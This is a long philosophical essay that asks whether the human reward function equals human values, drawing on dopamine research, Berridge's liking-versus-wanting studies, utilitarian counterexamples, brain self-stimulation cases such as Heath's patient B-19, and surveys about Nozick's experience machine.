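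Stimulating rats' dopamine systems made them pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more enjoyment of it. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, rate sugar and chocolate and vanilla milkshakes as pleasant as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about getting them.

The dopamine-depleted rats could also still learn. After being trained to dislike a sweet taste, they gaped at it. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded that dopamine is responsible for neither pleasure nor learning, but for "incentive salience", the pull of a reward or a sign of it. Their conclusion about learning is hard to reconcile with Steinberg's experiment, in which artificial bursts of dopamine activity made rats learn about a cue. Perhaps animals learn some things with dopamine and others without it, but in either case liking a reward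 is distinct from wanting it.

These results refute the idea that dopamine is pleasure, but reward could still be pleasure. If dopamine carries only the prediction error, pleasure could be the reward $r$ that the brain compares with its forecast.

Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, gives a reason to doubt even this. A hungry animal needs nutrition, but the gut takes a long time to assess a meal, and by then it is hard to tell which of the animal's actions deserves the credit. Dayan suggests that the pleasure of the taste is an early guess at what the food will turn out to be worth. The brain uses the guess to speed up learning and cancels it later. Leaving out discounting, he adds the guess, $\phi$ (phi), to the prediction error:

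$$\delta = r + [\phi(s') - \phi(s)] + V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose the guess for a very sweet drink with no nutritional value is 2. At the first sip, $\phi$ rises from 0 to 2, which adds 2 to the error and encourages the animal immediately. When digestion is over, $\phi$ falls back to 0, which subtracts the 2. The gut detected no nutrition, so $r$ was 0 throughout, and with experience the animal's overall forecast for the drink settles at 0. A bland but nourishing food brings no encouragement at the first mouthful, but the gut later produces a reward of 2, and the forecast settles at 2. Because the guesses always cancel, they can change how fast the animal learns but not what it ends up expecting.

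The evidence for this comes from experiments in which an animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another into its stomach. According to Dayan, they suggest that taste determines how much an animal likes something at the time, while a slower signal from the gut determines how much it then consumes. Animals' willingness to drink saccharin complicates his view, since it suggests either that the brain doesn't fully cancel its first guess at reward or that sweetness is a reward after all. But if he is right, someone who pursued only pleasure would be pursuing their brain's first guess at reward.

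One can still treat reward as pleasure by defining pleasure more broadly. In The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), Peter Carruthers counts the gut's signals about sugar and fat as pleasure that nobody feels. By that definition, the nutritional reward in Dayan's model could also be pleasure. But when hedonists say pleasure is good, they usually mean pleasure that somebody feels, and unconscious signals from the gut do not obviously make anyone's life better.

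### Wanting salt before tasting it

If animals wanted things because they remembered enjoying them, they would not want something that had only ever disgusted them. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested this with twelve rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (2013). They delivered a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater through a tube into the rats' mouths, because rats will not normally drink it.

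A metal lever slid out of the wall while a sound played before each dose of salt. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a dose of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt shortage. A salt shortage makes intensely salty tastes pleasant, but these rats had no way of knowing that. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that laboratory animals almost never run short of salt because their food contains plenty.

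The next day the levers appeared without any solution. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any previous day. They were no keener than before on the sugar lever and still ignored the third, so the injections had not simply made them more active. Later that day they tasted the salt again and showed that they now liked it, but this did not make the lever more attractive. Once their salt levels were back to normal, they partly returned to avoiding it.

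An earlier study, *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, found a similar effect with places. Rats drank a salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. When they were short of salt, they preferred the compartment where they had drunk the salt solution, even though both compartments were now empty. In both studies, the rats seem to have remembered what a cue meant and reassessed its appeal when their bodies changed.

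Mike Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula. Writing $m$ for what the rat has learned about the cue and $\kappa$ (kappa) for the effect of its present bodily state, the cue's pull is

$$\tilde{V} = m + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s')$$

Suppose $m$ is −2 and the last term, which covers later events, is 0. In the rat's normal state, $\kappa$ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pull is −2, so the rat keeps away. If a salt shortage raises $\kappa$ to 20, the logarithm is about 3 and the pull becomes +1. For a learner that relied only on the temporal-difference rule, the pull would still be −2, and it would take several pleasant tastes of salt to raise it above 0.

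So wanting depends on more than past pleasure. But over 80 per cent of the rats also licked their lips or made similar signs of enjoyment at the salt lever before they had tasted the salt again, so the study does not show wanting without liking. The rats may have approached because the prospect of salt had become pleasant. The effect may also be limited to attractive cues. In some earlier experiments, rats short of salt did not work out that they should perform an action that earned it until they had tasted it again.

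The study does not refute the identity claim either. A reward function that takes the body's salt level as an input rewards salt during a shortage, which is when the rats wanted it. The result is a bigger problem for Pober's theory that desires are expectations of reward, if those expectations can come only from past rewards. Dopamine's role is also less clear than it first seemed. The salt lever and the shortage together raised a marker of recent activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors there did not change the animals' appetite for salt.

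### Do people want only pleasure?

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. Jeremy Bentham opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) with the claim that pain and pleasure govern everything people do. The view is appealing because it explains a wide range of behavior with a single motive. People eat, work and fall in love because they enjoy it or expect to, and they tend to give up hobbies that have stopped being fun. The view can even explain why a father gets up at night for a crying baby, since he would feel worse if he lay there listening.

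The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler made the classic objection, and Sidgwick developed it. Many pleasures depend on wanting something other than pleasure. A chess player enjoys winning because she wants to win, and someone who did not care about the result would get little pleasure from it. Her desire to win comes before the pleasure and helps to explain it. A hedonist can reply that she learned to want to win because early wins felt good, but that explains only where her desire came from.

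A popular modern argument against the view starts from the fact that most people say they would refuse to spend the rest of their lives attached to a machine that gave them the greatest possible pleasure. Because people can be wrong about what they want, the argument also relies on evidence that liking and wanting depend on partly separate systems in the brain. If a person can want something without liking it, then pleasure is not the only thing people want.

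The second step shows that the brain can drive people towards things they don't enjoy, but not that they value those things. A smoker's craving for cigarettes they don't enjoy is a good counterexample to psychological hedonism, but it doesn't show that cigarettes are worth wanting. Someone could accept the results of all of Berridge's experiments and still believe that, on reflection, people would endorse only pleasure.

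Even as a claim about motives, the argument depends on finding cases in which someone wants something but is not motivated by expected pleasure or relief. Berridge and Aldridge help describe such a case by distinguishing between predicted pleasure, experienced pleasure, remembered pleasure, and the weight an option has in a person's decision. Suppose a smoker remembers the pleasure of his last cigarette as a 2, predicts that the next will be a 2, and finds that it is. If the sight of an open packet makes him go to as much trouble as he would for a predicted 8, something besides predicted pleasure is motivating him.

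Hedonists can explain addiction with opponent-process theory, which says that a drug's pleasant effect sets off an unpleasant reaction that grows with repeated use, until the addict takes the drug mainly to escape the distress of being without it. Robinson and Berridge agree that many addicts do this, but point out that others relapse months or years after withdrawal is over, and that cocaine is addictive although it causes only weak withdrawal. On their theory, repeated use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to reminders of the drug, so they want it more whether or not they like it more.

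Their most striking example is an experiment by Marian Fischman in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose had no detectable effect on the heart, and the users could not feel it. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A hedonist can say that they felt an unconscious pleasure, and Berridge also allows for liking that people are unaware of, but this explanation would need some evidence of the pleasure other than the button presses themselves.

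Carruthers gives a more everyday example in an unpublished draft, *Liking versus Wanting*. (Richard Holton and Berridge had already published a similar account, and Carruthers asks readers to cite theirs.) When he takes a break from writing to play solitaire, he often decides that the next game will be the last. If he loses, he finds himself starting another, although he no longer enjoys it, expects no pleasure from winning, and would be happy to go back to work.

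He thinks that such wants are goals. People can form a goal by imagining their options, feeling good or bad about each, and choosing. A cue can also create a goal directly, without any pleasant thought of the result. An addict who sees a syringe, for example, forms the goal of taking the drug, then plans how to achieve it and becomes upset when something gets in the way, as anyone with a goal would. This explains why addicts can be resourceful, which would be puzzling if they acted only from habit.

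Carruthers argues that cues can create goals directly, citing rats that have learned to pull a chain for food. If an experimenter gives them a drug that would make the food disgust them, they still pull hard at first and stop only after coming into contact with the food again. A person who imagined eating something that had made them ill would feel disgust immediately, so Carruthers infers that the rats were not imagining the food.

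The salt-depleted rats behaved differently, since they changed their attitude to the lever before tasting anything. Carruthers's direct route cannot easily explain this, because it relies on the memory of a past reward, and the salt had never been rewarding. His other route, in which an animal responds with pleasure to the thought of the result, better fits both this behavior and the rats' signs of enjoyment. So wanting and pleasure may have worked together in the salt study, even though writers often use it to show that wanting is independent of pleasure.

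Carruthers's later book *Human Motives* (2024) returns to the question of whether people act only for pleasure, and gives pleasure and displeasure a central place in decisions. On The Brains Blog, he explains that a desire includes both an urge to act and a feeling that its object is good or bad. The feeling influences decisions directly, while the urge does so mostly indirectly, because resisting it takes effort and is unpleasant.

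Carruthers thinks that whether this supports Bentham's view depends on what pleasure is. Bentham was right if pleasure is a good quality of experiences and people choose whatever promises more of it. Carruthers argues instead that pleasure represents its object as good, much as seeing an apple represents it as red. When a mother thinks with pleasure of her son getting well, her pleasure presents his recovery as good. She wants him to recover, just as someone who reaches for an apple because it looks ripe wants the apple, not the experience of seeing it. Carruthers therefore thinks people can be genuinely altruistic and can do their duty for its own sake.

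Barlassina (2020) defends a rival account in *Beyond good and bad*, which argues that an experience is pleasant because it commands the person to get more of that same experience. If so, the mother's pleasure directs her towards more pleasant thoughts, and we need a further explanation of how it directs her towards her son. This account is closer to Bentham's view, though a person who receives such a command might also want other things.

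Experiments on altruism also provide evidence that does not depend on a theory of pleasure. In a well-known experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, volunteers watched a woman who was apparently receiving electric shocks, and they could choose to take her place. When leaving was easy, most of those who felt little sympathy for her left, but most of those who felt a lot took her place. If the sympathetic volunteers had wanted only to stop feeling upset, leaving would have been easier. A hedonist can reply that they expected to feel guilty if they left, which Batson tried to rule out in later experiments. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he concludes that people have motives beyond self-interest.

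Even if pleasure guided every decision, it would not determine what people value. Carruthers holds that pleasure represents adaptive value, which is roughly what helps a creature survive and reproduce. Like eyesight, pleasure can misrepresent things, and a person can know when it does. Someone on a diet can enjoy the thought of a third slice of cake and still judge that it isn't worth having.

### Is pleasure the only good?

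Hedonism about well-being is the view that a person's life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering, no matter who feels it. Someone could accept the first view and still think it right to put promises, or their own family, ahead of total happiness.

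Sidgwick made the best-known case for the hedonist view of the good in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He asked readers to consider goods such as knowledge, beauty and virtue apart from any effect on anyone's conscious life. Considered this way, a painting nobody will ever see, or a truth nobody will ever know, no longer seems worth having. He added that when people have to choose between such goods, they tend to justify their choice by the happiness it will bring. He also thought that people often do better by not aiming at pleasure directly, and he used this to explain why so many believe they care more about other things.

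The main objection to hedonism is that two lives can feel the same and not be equally good. Besides the machine that produces perfect experiences, philosophers use the example of a businessman who dies happy, believing that his wife loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they actually despise him. Most people would not want his life for their children. Hedonists reply that this reaction comes from experience of ordinary deception, which usually ends in misery, and that people find it hard to believe a deception could never end that way. That may weaken the objection, but many people who fully accept that the deception never made the businessman miserable still pity him.

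Even if Sidgwick is right about well-being, it does not follow that the human reward function is the same as human values, because people can value other things more than their own well-being. A woman might agree that a quiet job would make her happier, and so make her life go better, but still take a miserable job that pays for her brother's treatment because she values his health more.

Hedonistic utilitarianism goes further and counts the pleasure in all lives, not just one. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu gives a newer argument in *The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism* (2010). He argues that people disagree deeply about morality, and at least one side of any disagreement is wrong, so most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. He thinks introspection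 is an exception, because people can tell that pleasure is good by attending to the experience of it, just as they can tell that an experience of lemon yellow is bright. He concludes that people should believe that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that, and give up their other moral beliefs.

Critics answer that looking inward reveals only what pleasure is like, not that more pleasure is always better or that nothing else is good. Sinhababu does not need introspection to rule out other goods, since he does that by arguing that nobody has a reliable way of detecting them. He can also say that if goodness belongs to the experience itself, it does not matter who has the experience. But philosophers who enjoy pleasure as much as he does have looked inward and not found what he finds, and by his own reasoning such disagreement should cast doubt on the method. His argument also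 assumes that there are moral truths to discover, and a sceptic could use the same disagreements to argue that there are none.

Critics also say that utilitarianism can defeat itself. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) imagines someone who jumps a queue because she thinks her time is worth more than other people's. If everyone reasoned like this, there would be no queues. Utilitarians usually reply that their theory is a standard for judging acts, not a method for making decisions, and that people often produce more happiness by following a rule. Roff thinks this reply fails whenever breaking the rule would clearly do more good.

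The argument against equating the human reward function with human values requires only that some people sincerely accept utilitarianism after careful thought, not that utilitarianism is true.

### The utilitarian as a counterexample

Hedonistic utilitarianism may seem the moral theory most compatible with the claim that the human reward function is the same as human values, because it holds that pleasure is the only good. Roff argues that a reinforcement learner is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian". Both judge present actions by their future effects, try to maximise something, and rely on a simple signal of how well they are doing: reward for the learner and pleasure for the utilitarian.

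But they add up different things. A learner's return includes only its own rewards, while a hedonistic utilitarian adds up everyone's pleasure:

$$W = \sum_i \sum_t p_{i,t}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the pleasure minus the suffering of person $i$ at time $t$. The sum covers every person, including those the utilitarian will never meet, and each counts equally. Most learners discount later rewards, while Sidgwick held that the date of a pleasure does not by itself affect its worth. An engineer could build a learner whose reward was $W$ if she could measure it. Human brains don't work this way, because a person's reward signal responds only to what happens in their own brain.

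Suppose five strangers are trapped in a flooding mine. A woman can save them by opening a drain, but the water will drown her. She is a hedonistic utilitarian and has thought about her view for years. If she stays out of danger, she can expect 20 more years with 10 units of pleasure in each, or 200 in all. If she opens the drain, each of the five can expect the same, for a total of 1,000. According to her theory, she should open the drain, and she agrees.

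For simplicity, we can treat her reward as her pleasure and ignore discounting. If she stays safe, she will feel guilty. If the guilt reduces her pleasure by 50 units, her return is still 150. If she opens the drain, her return consists of a few minutes of fear and perhaps some pride. The strangers' 1,000 units of pleasure aren't part of her return because they never reach her brain, and most of them come after she has died. According to the identity claim, a woman who understood all this would endorse staying safe, but she endorses opening the drain.

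She does not have to succeed. She might lose her nerve, and the fear that stopped her could be a good example of her reward function at work. But her values are what she endorses on reflection, and she would see her retreat as a failure to live up to them.

A defender of the identity claim may suspect that the utilitarian really wants to be a heroine. This is surely true of some people who call themselves utilitarians, but the defender needs evidence from outside the theory to say that it is true of all of them. We can also remove the attraction of being a heroine by adding to the case that nobody will ever know what she did.

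A better reply is that her guilt might be much worse than 50 units. If it made the rest of her life unbearable, dying would bring the higher return, and her values and her reward would agree. This may be true of some people. But suppose she knows her guilt would fade within a month, or that a doctor could remove it with a pill. Her return from staying safe goes back up to almost 200, but her opinion of what she ought to do doesn't change, because on her theory her guilt was always a small part of the total.

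The defender might also say that the thought of five happy strangers rewards her now, before she dies. One can say this about any choice, which is a reason to be wary of it. Even if it is true, the reward comes from believing that the strangers will be happy, whether or not they will be. If a friend lied to her that they had already escaped, she would have the pleasant thought and 20 more years of life. This would be excellent by the standard of reward but a disaster by her own, since the total would be 200 instead of 1,000.

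### Why sympathy does not close the gap

The most promising reply appeals to sympathy. People feel good when they see others happy, so perhaps a person's reward function already includes other people's pleasure. One could write the reward at a given moment as

$$r = p_{\text{own}} + \sum_i w_i \hat{p}_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is how happy person $i$ seems to be and $w_i$ is how strongly this affects the person doing the sympathising. For this to match the utilitarian total, every weight would have to be 1 and every impression would have to be correct, for everyone there is.

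Sympathy, unlike the utilitarian total, gives people different weights. Suppose that a woman's sympathy gives a weight of 0.5 to a close friend's pleasure and 0.1 to that of a stranger she can see. She can give her friend 10 units of pleasure or give five strangers 4 units each. Sympathy favours her friend, by 5 to 2, whereas the utilitarian total favours the strangers, by 20 to 10. If the strangers live abroad and she never hears of them, she has no impression of their happiness, so her sympathy doesn't count it. This pattern is familiar, though the numbers are invented. Batson and his colleagues have studied similarity and the wish to nurture as two possible sources of sympathy for strangers. Either would make a person care more about some strangers than others, even if they can all suffer equally.

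A utilitarian knows that her sympathy can mislead her, and she corrects for it. When a charity's photograph of one child moves her more than a report about a thousand, she still sends her money to the thousand. She corrects her sympathy as she corrects her eyesight when a distant tower looks small. If the reward she got from sympathy were her standard, she would have no reason to correct it, and her stronger response to the photograph would mean that she valued helping the one child more.

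The defender can say that the utilitarian learned to make this correction through reward, perhaps because her teachers praised her consistency. That would support the origin claim, which she could accept. She could also try to train her sympathies until she cared as much about a stranger as about a friend. Her reward would then agree with her values more often, but it would still depend on her beliefs about other people's happiness and end when she died.

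## Choosing or refusing direct stimulation of the reward system

The utilitarian who would drown to save five strangers gives up reward for other people. Wireheading, or direct stimulation of the reward system, is a simpler test because it need not affect anyone else. A person who valued only what their reward function rewards should want as much stimulation as they could get. Since the 1950s, researchers have let animals and a few patients stimulate their own brains, and philosophers have asked many more people what they would do with an imaginary device.

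Someone who keeps pressing a button to stimulate their reward system may enjoy the stimulation, crave the next press, or approve of pressing after thinking it over. Each of these can happen without the others, and only approval would show that the person values the stimulation in the reflective sense.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

James Olds, working with Peter Milner at McGill University, discovered by accident in 1953 that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. He had put the rat in an open enclosure and was using a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept going back to the place where it had last received a shock, according to a memoir of Olds in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that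 rats would also learn to press a lever for the current.

In one version of the experiment, Olds placed a pedal where a rat would step on it when looking out of the box. With the current off, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, they stepped on it at least 200 times an hour from the start. In later experiments, some rats pressed a lever thousands of times an hour and crossed an electrified grid to reach it, tolerating stronger shocks than they would for food.

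Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats access to food for only a short period each day, during which they could also press a lever for stimulation. Some spent so much of that time pressing for stimulation that they starved. This shows how strongly stimulation competed with hunger while the rats were at the lever, but not that they judged it worth dying for, since rats presumably don't know that missing meals will eventually kill them.

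The effect also depends on where the electrode is. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down sharply after four to eight hours.

Olds called these sites "pleasure centers" in 1956, but in his last publication, in 1977, he wrote that it was still an open question whether they had anything like pleasure in common. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein gave a reason for doubt in 1991. Stimulating the hypothalamus made their rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but the rats' facial reactions to sugar showed no extra enjoyment, and some gaped as if it were bitter. The current itself might still have felt good, though animals that work to turn it on will often work to turn it off again. The experiments therefore show craving, or at least a very strong drive, but not clearly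 pleasure, and they can't show endorsement because rats aren't capable of it.

The rats may not have been getting much reward. An ordinary reward stops producing a prediction error once the learner expects it, but an electrode might produce the error directly. Suppose the current keeps the error at 5 however much reward the rat predicts, and the rat adds half of each error to its prediction. The predicted reward for pressing the lever then rises by 2.5 with every press and never settles. The rat would act as if pressing the lever would bring an enormous reward, although the actual reward might be small or absent. David Redish proposed in 2004 that addictive drugs such as cocaine work in roughly this way.

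The rats' behaviour fits this idea only partly. They often begin a session slowly, and rats that have given up pressing quickly resume after a free burst of current. A rat whose forecast had been climbing for days should have hurried to the lever without needing the free burst. Still, the idea shows that frantic pressing is poor evidence of high reward, just as it is of pleasure.

### Heath's patient B-19

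The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University, put electrodes into the brains of psychiatric patients. His most famous subject, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old man who had been in hospital repeatedly with suicidal depression. In 1972 Heath reported that stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. B-19 could stimulate himself by pressing a button. He pressed it up to thousands of times, and pleaded for a few more presses whenever the staff took it away.

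The treatment was partly meant to change the sexual orientation of B-19, who was gay, and Heath tested whether stimulation would lead him to have sex with a female prostitute. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describes him as consenting, but it is hard for a suicidal patient to refuse his own psychiatrist. The ethics paper *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* uses another experiment by Heath's group, from 1963, as a clear example of mind control. The researchers put electrodes into eight structures in a man's brain, labelled the structures "rewarding" or "aversive", and kept changing which ones his lever and button activated.

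These ethical faults also weaken the evidence. A patient who depends on the experimenter has reasons to cooperate that are unrelated to how the current feels, and Heath, who hoped for a success, wrote the descriptions himself. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure*, point out that Heath never quotes B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt good. The stimulation didn't replace sex for him but made him want it more, just as it made him want to press the button more. According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Heath wondered whether B-19 was poor at expressing his feelings. That is possible, but the main evidence of pleasure would still be Heath's own description.

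Heath's paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* reports that two patients stimulated some parts of their brains very often for reasons other than pleasure. One of them said the current brought him close to recalling a memory, and he kept pressing the button to try to retrieve it.

Stimulation near B-19's electrode can feel pleasant, though. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes septal stimulation in pain patients. In one group of 19, 12 got partial relief, and stronger current brought a feeling of well-being and relaxation, although another doctor found it caused flushing and nausea. So B-19 may well have felt some pleasure. His craving is much better established, but nothing in the record shows what he thought of it on reflection, since craving alone would have led him to plead for a few more presses.

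### The woman who asked her family to limit her access

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself, and she soon found that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which grew stronger when she turned the dial towards its maximum.

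At her worst, she stimulated herself all day. She neglected her family, stopped washing, and tampered with the device to get more current. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she continued even though the stimulation sometimes disturbed her heart rhythm. Over two years, she became almost completely inactive and had frequent attacks of anxiety.

Berridge and Kringelbach find no clear evidence of pleasure in this case either. They emphasise a clinic session in which she felt extremely thirsty and described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety. Their conclusion seems too strong, because the case report, in a passage that Mind Hacks reproduces, describes her response as pleasurable. She probably felt some pleasure, along with a craving far out of proportion to it.

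Her case also bears on endorsement, because at times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she soon demanded it back. If a person's values are whichever desires win in the end, she valued the stimulator more than the limits. But she asked for limits with her whole life in view, including her family and her health, whereas she demanded the device after a short time without it, as a smoker demands a cigarette. Portenoy and colleagues also found that the current impaired her verbal abilities, so her judgement during stimulation is suspect. This doesn't prove that the request for limits came from her values and the demand did not, but it does mean that her constant use of the device isn't evidence that she approved of it.

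### How much euphoria should a patient have?

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discusses a calmer case, that of a 33-year-old German man who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, when the man came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety on a scale up to 10.

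At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety disappeared, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety jumped to 7. They settled on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The man gave in, but after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

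This case is better evidence of pleasure than anything Heath published about B-19, because it rests on the patient's own ratings and words. It doesn't show craving, since the man made a polite request and accepted the answer. It also comes closest of these cases to endorsement, because he had felt the strongest settings, spent a night at a moderate one, and still wanted more. But he wanted a better mood to take home to his ordinary life, and he had found 5 volts too much, which suggests that more stimulation wasn't always better for him.

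Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins find no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier, even healthy people. Their objections are practical: nobody has shown that it benefits people, it could do severe harm, and it is expensive. They add that doctors don't have to raise stimulation above the usual therapeutic level just because a patient asks, since heart patients don't choose their pacemaker settings either. Lone Frank replies in Nautilus that people know their own moods far better than their heart rhythms, which seems right. But someone in an abnormally elevated mood may be a poor judge of whether it is good for them. The three researchers therefore recommend looking at how a given level of happiness affects the different parts of a person's life. By that standard, happiness is one of the good things in a life, and a person can have too much of it.

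In *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, Schermer discusses another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was very happy with her brain stimulation although it hadn't reduced her symptoms. Her satisfaction is some evidence that she endorsed the treatment, even if she formed her opinion while the stimulation was affecting her mood.

Stimulation can also create desires without any pleasure. In 2008 Schlaepfer and his colleagues reported on depressed patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, who usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. During stimulation, one man remarked that he had never visited Cologne's cathedral and planned to go, which he did the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again after 12 years. Neither patient seems to have wanted more current. An observer who knew only that the current had acted on their reward systems could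 not have guessed what they wanted.

### The pleasure button and the experience machine

Philosophers usually discuss a different device, which Robert Nozick imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His machine could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe it was all really happening. Nozick thought people have reason not to plug in, because they want to do things and not just experience doing them, because they want to be a certain sort of person, and because the machine would cut them off from any reality deeper than what people can make.

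A pleasure button offers much less than a machine that simulates whole experiences. A novelist might agree to a machine that let her experience writing her best book but refuse a button that gave her only bliss. Someone else might accept the button to relieve pain but refuse the machine because it would deceive him. So we can't infer what people would say about one device from their answers about the other.

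The two devices also test different versions of the identity claim. A button bypasses Barto's critic, the part of the nervous system that produces reward signals. Anyone who holds that the reward function rewards meals and not electric current can therefore accept that people refuse the button. Nozick's machine leaves the critic working normally but supplies it with false meals and false friends. The brain responds to these exactly as it would to real ones, so it is harder to explain why a person who values only what is rewarding should care about the difference.

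### The argument from refusal

The argument from refusal is the general argument against the identity claim, applied to wireheading. It has three premises: wireheading would bring a person more reward than any other life open to them, many people who understand this would refuse wireheading, and their refusal expresses their values.

No existing device makes the first premise true. The woman with the thalamic electrode had anxiety attacks and her life was ruined, and the man in Tübingen became anxious again at 5 volts. Someone who declines a brain implant today may just want to avoid surgery and harms that outweigh the benefits. The argument therefore depends on an imaginary device that works perfectly, and on people believing that it would.

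That belief matters a great deal. Suppose an ordinary life brings a reward of 4 a year, the machine brings 10 if it works, and a machine that fails brings −10. If $p$ is the probability that it works, the machine's expected reward is

$$10p - 10(1 - p) = 20p - 10$$

This is greater than 4 only if $p$ is above 0.7. A person who cared only about reward should therefore refuse if she thought there was a 40 per cent chance of failure. Even if a survey describes the machine as perfect, she may say no because she doesn't quite believe it.

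### What the surveys found

Nozick didn't test his guess about what people would choose. When Dan Weijers (2014) put Nozick's choice to students, 84 per cent refused to plug in. But many of them gave reasons the story was supposed to rule out, such as that the machine might break down.

A second explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene illustrates it by reversing the choice. In his scenario, you learn that your life so far has been a program you chose forty years ago, and you can either go back to it and forget the interruption or leave for good. If you would refuse both to enter a machine and to leave one, a preference for reality can't explain both choices.

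Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that their lives were simulated by a machine and to choose whether to leave it. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent wanted to leave. Only 13 per cent wanted to leave among those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison. Those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco were equally divided. De Brigard concluded that people refuse to enter the machine mainly because they prefer the life they have.

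Status quo bias seems to explain part of the refusal. If people cared only about living in reality, about as many should leave the machine as refuse to enter it. In De Brigard's study 54 per cent chose to leave, while in Weijers's 84 per cent refused to enter. The gap suggests that up to 30 percentage points of the refusals come from something other than a preference for reality, though the two studies used different students and different wording. The percentages are also rough because they appear to come from groups of 24 people, so one person's answer shifts a result by about four points, which is the whole difference between 54 and 50 per cent.

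But status quo bias can't explain why about half of the students in two of the groups wanted to leave, since leaving meant giving up the only life they knew. If they were moved only by reward and habit, they would leave only if they expected real life to be more pleasant. In that case, the promise of riches in Monaco should have persuaded more of them to leave, and it didn't. The answers from students told they were prisoners in real life show that people don't value reality above everything else. This doesn't support the identity claim, which requires that people place no value on reality itself.

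People may also stay in the machine for reasons other than reward. In Greene's story, the woman says that your friends, loved ones and projects will be there if you go back. A father who returned because he couldn't bear to leave his children would be acting out of love, even though the children were part of a program. Anyone who calls his attachment a bias is assuming that it isn't one of his values.

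Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students to choose for a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine. This time 55 per cent chose the machine. The result weakens the claim that almost everyone prefers reality, but the students may have picked what would make the stranger happy as the safe choice, since they couldn't tell what else he cared about. They might still refuse the machine for themselves.

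Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared people's willingness to use Nozick's machine themselves with their willingness to take a pill. In their two experiments, 29 per cent said they would use the machine, 53 per cent would take a pill that improved their experiences, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their abilities. Fear of the machine, or of being cut off from the world, therefore explains many refusals, but 47 per cent still declined the experience pill. The popularity of the ability pill shows that people don't object to enhancement as such, though many who would accept help in doing things better would refuse help in feeling better about what they do.

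The study closest to wireheading is Kelly Inglis's *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine* (2021). It describes an imaginary machine that gives pleasure without a simulated world, with everyone connected to it. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future. Since everybody would be connected, respondents could not object that they would be abandoning their families. But they were judging a future for all humanity, which differs from choosing for oneself, and some may have thought more about the end of civilisation than about pleasure.

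Together these surveys support the second premise for imaginary devices. Between about half and nearly everyone refuses the device, depending on the question, even when the choice removes some of the more obvious distractions. Someone in pain might choose differently if the device were real.

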